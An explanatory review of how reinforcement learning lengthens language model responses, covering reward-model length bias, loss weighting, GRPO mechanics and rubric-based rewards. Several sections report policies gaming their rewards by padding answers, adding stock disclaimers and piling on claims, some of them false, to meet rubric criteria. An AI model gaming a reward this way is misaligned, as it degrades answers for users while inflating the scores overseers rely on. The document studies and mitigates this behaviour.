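# Response length growth and length bias in reinforcement learning of language models

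## How reinforcement learning changes the length of a response

Reinforcement learning is usually a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates each response, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Responses often grow longer over many rounds of this process. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer open-ended questions, and its mean answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to solve mathematics and coding problems by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses throughout its training, and many readers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Longer responses take more computation and more of the reader's time,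 and whether they are worth it depends on what causes the growth.

### Length as a series of chances to stop

The model being trained is a policy, which means it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The response ends when the software draws the stop token, which is one of the possible tokens, or when the text reaches a maximum length set by the developers and the software cuts it off, which is called truncation.

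*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, contrasts reinforcement learning of language models with older reinforcement learning, where the environment usually ends an episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails, or runs out of steps. A language model's policy determines the length of its response, and that length then affects the policy's training.

This procedure doesn't require the model to fix a length in advance. If the stop token had a probability of 0.5% at every position, the mean response would be 200 tokens long. Halving that probability would double the mean to 400, even though the probability at each position would fall by only 0.25 percentage points. In real text, the stop token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and fairly likely after a final answer, so the length depends mostly on what the model does at relatively few positions.

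### The policy gradient

The update follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $J$ is the expected reward, and the expectation runs over prompts and sampled responses. The advantage $A$ is the reward of the response minus a baseline, which is the reward one would have expected. The update pushes the probability of every token in the response up if $A$ is positive and down if $A$ is negative.

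The model usually receives one reward, at the end, for the whole response. Every token, including the stop token, then gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. When a response with a positive advantage continues at a point where it could have ended, the update makes continuing there more likely and stopping less likely.

Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so pushes of equal strength on every token, weighted by how often each occurs, cancel out. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 or 1 would push up the probability of every correct response and give wrong responses no push.

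### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a second network trained on comparisons in which people, or another model, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it learns scores $r$ such that the first response beats the second with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance of winning. Training uses only which response won, not why, so the score can reflect any feature that tends to go with winning, including length.

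A verifiable reward does not have to be learned. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the simplest version, which gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This rule has no term for length, but the token limit still makes length affect the reward, because a truncated response has usually not reached its answer and so scores 0.

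Training against a reward model normally includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, typically the policy before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty because a program that checks answers does not have this limitation. The penalty does not reliably limit length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled $\beta$, mean length fell from 230 tokens to 120 on their question-answering data, but only from 257 to 250 on technical questions, and it rose slightly in dialogue, from 94 to 97.

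### PPO, GRPO and a group of four

Most early work with reward models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several update steps on the same batch of responses. If these steps move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling, PPO ignores any further push on that token in the same direction. It also trains a value model, a network that predicts the eventual reward from each unfinished response. PPO measures the advantage against these predictions, so the advantage can differ from token to token.

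Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model, which is expensive to train. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set it out, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. Take four responses, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages come out at plus and minus one. The lengths in this table are invented.

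| Response | Correct | Reward | Advantage | Length in tokens | Advantage × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1 | 300 | +300 |
| B | yes | 1 | +1 | 500 | +500 |
| C | no | 0 | −1 | 200 | −200 |
| D | no | 0 | −1 | 400 | −400 |

If only one of the four responses had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would have had −0.58 each. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the rewards for that prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

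The group mean includes the response's own reward, although a baseline is not supposed to depend on the response being scored. Liu and colleagues note that this only rescales the result. In the table, a right answer's reward is 2/3 above the mean of the other three, and a wrong answer's is 2/3 below. Using the mean of all four shrinks both gaps to 1/2, three quarters of their size, without changing their direction.

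The last column of the table bears on length. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, start from the fact that a response which ends by itself contains exactly one stop token, while all its other tokens carry the text on. They count a push up on a continuing token as pressure towards length and a push up on the stop token as pressure against it. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the total reduces to the sum of advantage times length, and for right-or-wrong rewards to

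$$\Phi = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{incorrect}})$$

where $N$ is the group size, $\sigma$ here stands for the standard deviation of the rewards, and the two $L$s are mean lengths. In the table that is 4 × 0.5 × (400 − 300) = 200, so the pressure is upwards. So long as the loss gives every token the same weight, on this account, GRPO lengthens responses only when the right answers are longer than the wrong ones.

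I would treat the formula as a guide to direction and not to size.

It counts a token in the middle of a word the same as a token after a finished answer, where the model could plausibly have stopped. It also leaves out truncated responses, which contain no stop token. Those nearly always score zero, and their negative advantage favors shorter responses.

### Three causes of longer responses

Reward-side length bias means that the reward scores longer responses higher than their quality warrants. Long responses then get positive advantages, so training makes them more common. A sign of this bias is a gain in reward that disappears among responses of equal length. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bins, and on their question-answering data only 2% of the gain remained within the bins. However, longer answers may deserve some of their extra score, and this test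 cannot determine how much without an independent judgement of quality.

Changing only the reward should also affect this kind of growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO on a preference task raised the mean response length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat-quality benchmark. With a rescaled reward, the mean ended at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three reward configurations. Response length fell to almost nothing under plain GRPO, grew sharply under the proposed reward without its length penalty, and held steady with the penalty.

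Loss-side length bias comes from how the training loss weights tokens, with the reward unchanged. Many training programs divide each response's loss by its length, which the policy gradient above does not do. Each token in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as a token in a wrong response of 100. The typical symptom is that wrong answers keep lengthening while right ones do not, but changing only the loss gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, responses still grew as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers were much shorter. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of dividing by length. The bias can also run in the other direction, as in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), which attributes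 a drift towards short responses to the loss of GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probability of the whole response.

The remaining cause is that the task needs more reasoning. A model that checks its work gets more answers right, and checking takes tokens. If this is why responses grow, right answers should be longer than wrong answers to the same prompt, accuracy should rise with length, and the added text should contain actual reasoning steps. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used another model to label the reasoning in responses. Verification and backtracking rose from almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to about half. In most of the Qwen2.5 models trained in the study, length grew without such a rise.

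### Measuring length

Most training curves show the mean number of tokens per response. They should also show the mean for correct and for incorrect responses separately, and the truncation rate, which is the share of responses that hit the length limit.

Averaging length separately for correct and incorrect responses shows which ones are growing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the growth people read as learning to reason came from disproportionately longer wrong answers. Consistent with this, *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers to grade-school problems stayed at about 212 tokens while incorrect ones went from 281 to 295, though this shift is small and was measured on 100 questions. The wrong answers were also longer in the base model, as one would expect if hard questions lead to long attempts that fail, so a gap between the two means does not prove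 that the loss is biased.

The truncation rate depends on both the model and the length limit. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 tokens to 5,120 cut the rate from 9.6% to 3.2%. At the shorter limit, almost all the responses in which the checker found no answer had been truncated. The rate can also fall because the policy adapts. *PAEC* (2026) reports that with a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of responses ran over at the start of training and far fewer did later.

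Truncated responses strongly affect mean length. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered mean length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 while accuracy rose, and that the share of responses truncated at the 32,000-token limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. If each truncated response used all 32,000 tokens, the other responses averaged roughly 6,300 tokens before training and 6,000 after, so nearly all of the drop came from having fewer truncated responses. Zeng and colleagues track the mean length of untruncated responses separately for this reason. Responses from one of their models, Mistral-7B, grew longer because it was producing gibberish, much of it up to the limit.

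Any of these changes can produce the same rise in mean length. In the invented example below, a model's right and wrong answers both average 400 tokens before training, and each of four training runs raises the overall mean to 600.

| | Accuracy | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Truncation rate | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 400 | 400 | 0% | 400 |
| Run 1 | 50% | 600 | 600 | 0% | 600 |
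| Run 2 | 50% | 400 | 800 | 0% | 600 |
| Run 3 | 75% | 640 | 480 | 0% | 600 |
| Run 4 | 45% | 400 | 764 | 10% | 600 |

In Run 1, all responses get longer without getting better, which a reward that favors length might produce. Run 2 is consistent with a loss that penalizes long failures less, and Run 3 with a task where more work improves the results. In Run 4, a tenth of the responses reach the 2,400-token limit and the rest are unchanged. Without the truncation rate, Run 4 would look like Run 2.

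Even the full set of figures can be misleading, because training changes which prompts the model gets right. If easy problems take 200 tokens and hard ones take 1,000, the mean length of correct answers rises when the model begins to solve the hard ones, even if no answer to any given problem gets longer. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this effect. Separating the effects of the reward and the loss requires an experiment that changes only one of them and keeps the starting model, prompts and token limit fixed.

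## Why reward models trained on preferences favour longer answers

Longer outputs appeared in one of the first large experiments with human feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on their choices, and used PPO to train a summarizer against it. The researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which left little room for growth, but the trained models still wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones in the dataset. On news articles, which were not part of their summarization training, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. The human-written news summaries averaged 314 characters.

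To see how much of the improvement was due to length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summary lengths. They then set the lengths equal in the regression to estimate how each model would do without the extra text. The larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5%, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model.

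Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. They had people make small edits that improved existing summaries, and asked other people to compare the versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model chose the improved version almost exactly as often as people did (89.2% against 88.6%), according to an appendix whose figures for shortening edits differ slightly from those above. The result for shortening edits is good evidence of bias because those edits improved quality while reducing length. A cruder check gave less clear results. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, labelers chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time and the reward model 60.3%. On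 pairs from a smaller model, the figures were almost the same, at 54.4% and 54.3%.

Others soon reported similar findings. In 2022, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which means raising a reward model's score past the point where it still tracks what people want. Dubois, Li and colleagues also saw outputs lengthen in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation, across 4,000 outputs, between length and the score from a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Singhal and colleagues, researchers had mostly dismissed the growth in length as an artifact of PPO.

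### Three datasets, one recipe

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's apparent improvement came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Each run started from a model already trained to imitate example answers. They repeated the experiment on three datasets, with a separate reward model for each.

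The first dataset comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), in which people compared answers to open-ended questions, mostly from a Reddit forum. Stack consists of technical questions from the StackExchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains dialogue in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions that made it worse, such as a request for unhelpful output.

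| Dataset | Source of the preference | Pairs | Longer answer preferred | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | people | 19,600 | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | contrasting prompts | 40,000 | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

At evaluation the software cut answers off at 256 tokens. Nearly every Stack answer must have reached that limit after PPO, so the true growth was probably larger than the table shows. On WebGPT the limit during training was 156 tokens, but the model averaged 230 at evaluation, longer than any answer it had received a reward for. A plausible explanation is that training made the model unlikely to stop within the first 156 tokens and didn't train it to stop later. Unlike a program that checks final answers, a reward model may give an unfinished response a high score.

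### Non-length reward gain

Singhal and colleagues call the gain that remains within their 20-token length bins the non-length reward gain. It is the change in mean reward within each bin, averaged with more weight on bins that hold more answers:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{\sum_c n_c}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, before and after training combined, and $\bar r_b$ is their mean reward.

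Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short, with a mean reward of 0, and 20 are long, with a mean reward of 1. After training, 20 are short, with a mean of 0.1, and 80 are long, with a mean of 1.1. The overall mean rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The mean within each length group rises by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain (0.1/0.7) is not due to the shift towards longer answers.

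On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 in total and by 0.02 within length bins, or 2% of the total. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack's share was higher because its answers were already near the token limit, leaving less to gain from writing more, and because technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The 2% is a rough estimate, because a length bin can only show a change if it contains answers from both models, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths before and after ordinary PPO hardly overlapped. The researchers repeated the calculation for runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter. In these runs, the share of the gain not explained by length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

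When a long answer scores well because it gives a cause that the short one omits, the measure still counts the improvement as an effect of length.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

The next experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 gets 1, and one of 230 gets 0.53. The rest of the PPO procedure stayed the same, including the KL penalty.

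Singhal and colleagues compared the results using AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, which are OpenAI models prompted in various ways to choose between two answers. The table gives mean length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
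| PPO with length only | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO with length only, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Each comparison used 500 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, and the gaps between the reward model and the length formula are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. As far as these judges could tell, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that ignores the answer's content.

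The judges' liking for long answers can't by itself explain the WebGPT column, so training for length must have changed something besides length. The length-only run won 56% of its comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, 18 more than the starting model. Picking the longest of eight answers raised the mean to 141 tokens but won only 48%.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting model, so the policy may have to add description to lengthen its answers. The results on WebGPT and RLCD are consistent with this, since runs without the penalty produced longer answers and won less often. The Stack results provide little evidence either way, because every method produced answers of about 250 tokens and had a win rate between 57% and 59%.

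### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

The preference data favour longer answers only moderately, since always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one in 56% to 63% of pairs. The scores from reward models trained on these data are much more closely related to length. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers and computed the Pearson correlation between length and reward, which is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when there is a perfect positive one. The average correlation over prompts was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

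The rate at which longer answers are preferred and the correlation between reward and length measure different things. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a longer answer that scores 0.23 higher has a 55.7% chance of being preferred. If a reward model learned only this slight preference, and its score rose linearly with length, its scores would barely differ between answers, but their correlation with length would be exactly 1, because correlation ignores the size of the differences. The correlation falls only if the model also learns other features. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, only six points better than always choosing the longer one, so it can't have learned much besides length.

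Even a slight bias toward length in the reward model is enough to make the policy write longer answers. PPO reinforces whatever raises the score, and writing more is easier to learn than being right more often.

To find out why the reward models learned so little besides length, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. They subtracted the score of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one and averaged this lead over all passes except the first. Most pairs stayed close to zero, so the model hardly separated the two answers. When the researchers grouped pairs by average lead, the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with the lead. The shorter answer was preferred in most pairs that the model got confidently wrong, and the longer one in most that it got confidently right. They concluded that a small number of easy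 examples, in which the longer answer is preferred, may dominate the training.

Any reward model that relied heavily on length would produce this pattern, though, whatever the cause. If the score follows length, the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one when it is longer and lower when it is shorter. Removing the easy pairs is a better test, so the researchers trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of the data. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell on all three. Easy pairs may well contribute to the bias, but on RLCD and WebGPT most of it remained without them.

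### Changing the optimizer, then the data

If PPO were the source of the growth, changing PPO should stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

- tripling the KL penalty;
- rescaling the reward by its running mean and standard deviation;
- subtracting a penalty for length;
- replacing overlong answers in each batch with other answers, so that no update encouraged them.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first was the low-confidence selection just described. The second discarded examples until the longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. The third added mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, counts as better than an answer to a different prompt.

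The table gives mean length and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash means the paper gives no result. For the changes to PPO, results are missing because the reward failed to rise in training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Triple KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
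| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Overlong answers replaced | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Length-balanced pairs | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

None of the changes to PPO brought length down to that of the starting model, and all of them ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, two of them roughly halved the length without significantly lowering the win rate. Elsewhere, the changes either lowered quality, as the judges rated it, or made training fail. When the reward rises mainly with length, PPO can do little to raise it while length is held down.

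Balancing the pairs had its most notable effect on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on that reward averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. Since PPO was the same with and without balancing, the growth on Stack must have come from the reward. The judges preferred the balanced policy's answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This may partly be because they preferred complete answers, since ordinary PPO's answers ran into the token limit and two of the paper's three sample answers break off in mid-sentence.

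Balancing worked much less well on the other datasets. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but the resulting reward model was right in only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, although length no longer predicted which answer was preferred in the training pairs. Perhaps that reward model had learned to reward something like detail, which still comes with length in the policy's own answers.

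Adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. Yet the Stack answers stayed at the limit, and the RLCD answers were longer than under ordinary PPO. A lower correlation among sampled answers therefore does not guarantee shorter answers after training. PPO moves the policy towards answers that the starting model rarely writes, and the correlation doesn't measure how the reward behaves on those answers.

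Two further experiments in the appendix suggest that the preferences, rather than PPO, make answers longer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. And when the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Short refusals are often harmless, so we would expect this result if the reward determines whether answers grow. The answers did eventually start to look strange, which suggests that the policy could exploit this reward in other ways.

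### Whether longer answers deserve their scores

Longer answers can still be better, but a token count does not distinguish an improved answer from a rambling one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, and added a paragraph of explanation, some of it muddled. In another example, someone asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer became a rambling paragraph that discusses medical conditions and concludes that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

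Labelers may also prefer longer answers because of their instructions. Nakano and colleagues gave their labelers a rough order of priorities, in which additional helpful information came third, even if it did not answer the question directly, and the amount of irrelevant information came last. An answer with a few extra facts should often win under those rules, so some of the preference for length in the WebGPT data is by design. Different instructions can remove this preference. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

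People can also prefer a less accurate response. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that longer responses are more likely to contain errors, which a human evaluator may miss. If so, a reward model can reproduce its labelers' choices and still score long responses too highly.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges are a weaker point in their evidence. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human choices 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). This is reassuring about the judges in general, but people and models could agree partly because both prefer longer text. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, two later benchmarks that use model judges, include corrections for length for this reason. A length bias in the judges would most affect the length-only results, which depend entirely on them.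 The non-length reward gain and the correlations don't involve the judges, and the balanced Stack run won despite any preference for length they may have had.

The models were small and the reward models poor, but even near-human accuracy does not seem to rule out a bias towards length. The 61.5% accuracy on WebGPT is well below the 73% agreement that Nakano and colleagues measured between labelers, and reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than the original ones. Stiennon and colleagues had already built a much better reward model in 2020. It agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on one set of summaries, where labelers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, yet it also undervalued edits that shortened a summary.

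Later work suggests the problem is general. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) scored detailed, ordinary and concise GPT-4 responses with ten widely used reward models, and scores fell from detailed to concise on all ten. A concise response usually contains less information, so the drop is not entirely due to bias. Researchers were still proposing corrections for length bias in 2025, including *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and the doubling of Qwen3-8B's response length under standard GRPO is a 2026 result.

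It is harder to say how much of the preference for length a correction should remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero, since people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one and sometimes ask for more detail. If it is positive, a reward uncorrelated with length would undervalue answers that are long for good reason.

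## Longer answers under rubrics and model judges

Developers can also score open-ended answers without training a reward model on preferences. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have another language model, the judge, decide which criteria a response meets. Unlike a reward model, the judge doesn't have to infer from people's choices what makes an answer good. But models trained on rubrics still write longer and longer answers, probably because of the kind of criteria most rubrics contain.

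In the simplest case, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria into two kinds. Presence-based criteria require the response to include something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false statement.

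Adding text can make a response meet a presence-based criterion and will rarely make it stop meeting one. With absence-based criteria it is the other way round, since a new sentence can introduce an error but seldom removes one. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a headache, and the rubric has these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
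| States the maximum daily dose | 3 | met | met |
| Warns about stomach bleeding | 3 | not met | met |
| Tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor | 3 | not met | met |
| Contains no false statement | 1 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The long answer wins easily despite its error. If the last criterion had a weight of 6 and the others had a weight of 2 each, the short answer would win, 0.67 to 0.5.

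With the original weights, adding even a poor paragraph to the short answer can raise the expected reward. A paragraph with a 30% chance of meeting one more criterion and a 60% chance of containing a false statement changes the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.03. After the first false statement, further ones don't lower the reward, because the response has already failed the only criterion that penalizes them.

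Under GRPO, small differences in reward are enough to lengthen responses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, Han and colleagues' measure of the pressure on length becomes

$$\Phi = N\rho\,\sigma_L$$

where $N$ is the group size, $\rho$ the correlation between reward and length within the group, and $\sigma_L$ the standard deviation of the lengths. The scale of the rewards cancels out. If longer responses reliably meet more criteria, the pressure is the same whether each criterion adds 0.02 to the reward or 0.2.

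### Medical answers that nearly tripled in length

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts with existing rubrics. They also had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which it meets by leaving something out, carried 8.6%. Almost half of the weight was on criteria that required one specific assertion.

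With the stronger of two judges, the mean response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The weighted share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of those criteria with a stock sentence.

The researchers then compared length with the criteria met in 4,000 responses that eight checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave to 500 prompts. They subtracted each prompt's average first, so that differences between easy and hard prompts would not affect the result. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with meeting presence-based criteria and −0.005 with meeting absence-based ones.

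Some of the finer categories also fit the mechanism. Among presence-based criteria, those about style had the weakest correlation with length (0.113), as expected, since writing more does not make language clearer. Criteria that forbid particular content had a slightly negative correlation (−0.087). Criteria that require the judge to check correctness had a slightly positive one (0.068), which the mechanism doesn't predict.

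Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the rubrics caused the growth. They trained each configuration only once and did not try a rubric with different weights. The correlation across checkpoints is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated in this way, even if neither affects the other. Training the same model on a rubric that gives more weight to absence-based criteria would be a much better test.

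The researchers also gave the checkpoints prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Responses grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444, which shows that the habit of writing more carried over to new prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the effects were weaker on HealthBench, which gives absence-based criteria more weight (22.5%). But this model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so this weighting can't explain why its responses grew less.

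### Whether the extra text helped

Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

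The instructions for judging without a rubric probably contributed to this reversal. Under them, a response that listed many items, several of them wrong, was supposed to score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of response the training encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

The longer answers contained more errors. As responses to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they contained more factual claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect ones (0.204), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.008). The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

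### Replacing criteria during training

Once a response meets every criterion in a fixed rubric, further text earns no additional reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* describes a method that keeps supplying new criteria. The policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reasons about a sound clip before answering a question about it. Gemini-3.1-Pro receives the same clip, writes criteria for the reasoning, and judges eight responses at a time. At every training step, it proposes new criteria based on how the responses differ, and the method discards any criterion that all or none of the responses meet.

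Discarding those criteria makes sense under GRPO, since they do not affect the advantages, but it means the policy always has more criteria to satisfy. Some of the new criteria describe flaws, which should discourage padding, but the method still needed a length penalty to keep responses from growing.

That penalty takes the form of an extra reward term, $1 - n/L$, where $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ a reference length. If the rubric score has weight $\gamma$ in the total reward and the length term has weight $\delta$, adding $n$ tokens to meet a criterion of weight $w$ pays off only when

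$$\gamma w > \delta\,\frac{n}{L}$$

With $\gamma = \delta$, $L$ = 1,000 and $w$ = 0.2, adding a passage that meets the criterion increases the reward only if the passage is shorter than 200 tokens. The penalty keeps answers short, but it applies equally to useful and useless tokens.

### How much depends on the judge

A better judge reduces the growth in length but does not stop it. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical responses became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times as long with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. For science prompts, the factors were 2.4 and 1.6. The weaker judge more often accepted responses that met only part of a criterion or only touched on its topic. This may explain the difference, because adding loosely relevant text would earn credit more often.

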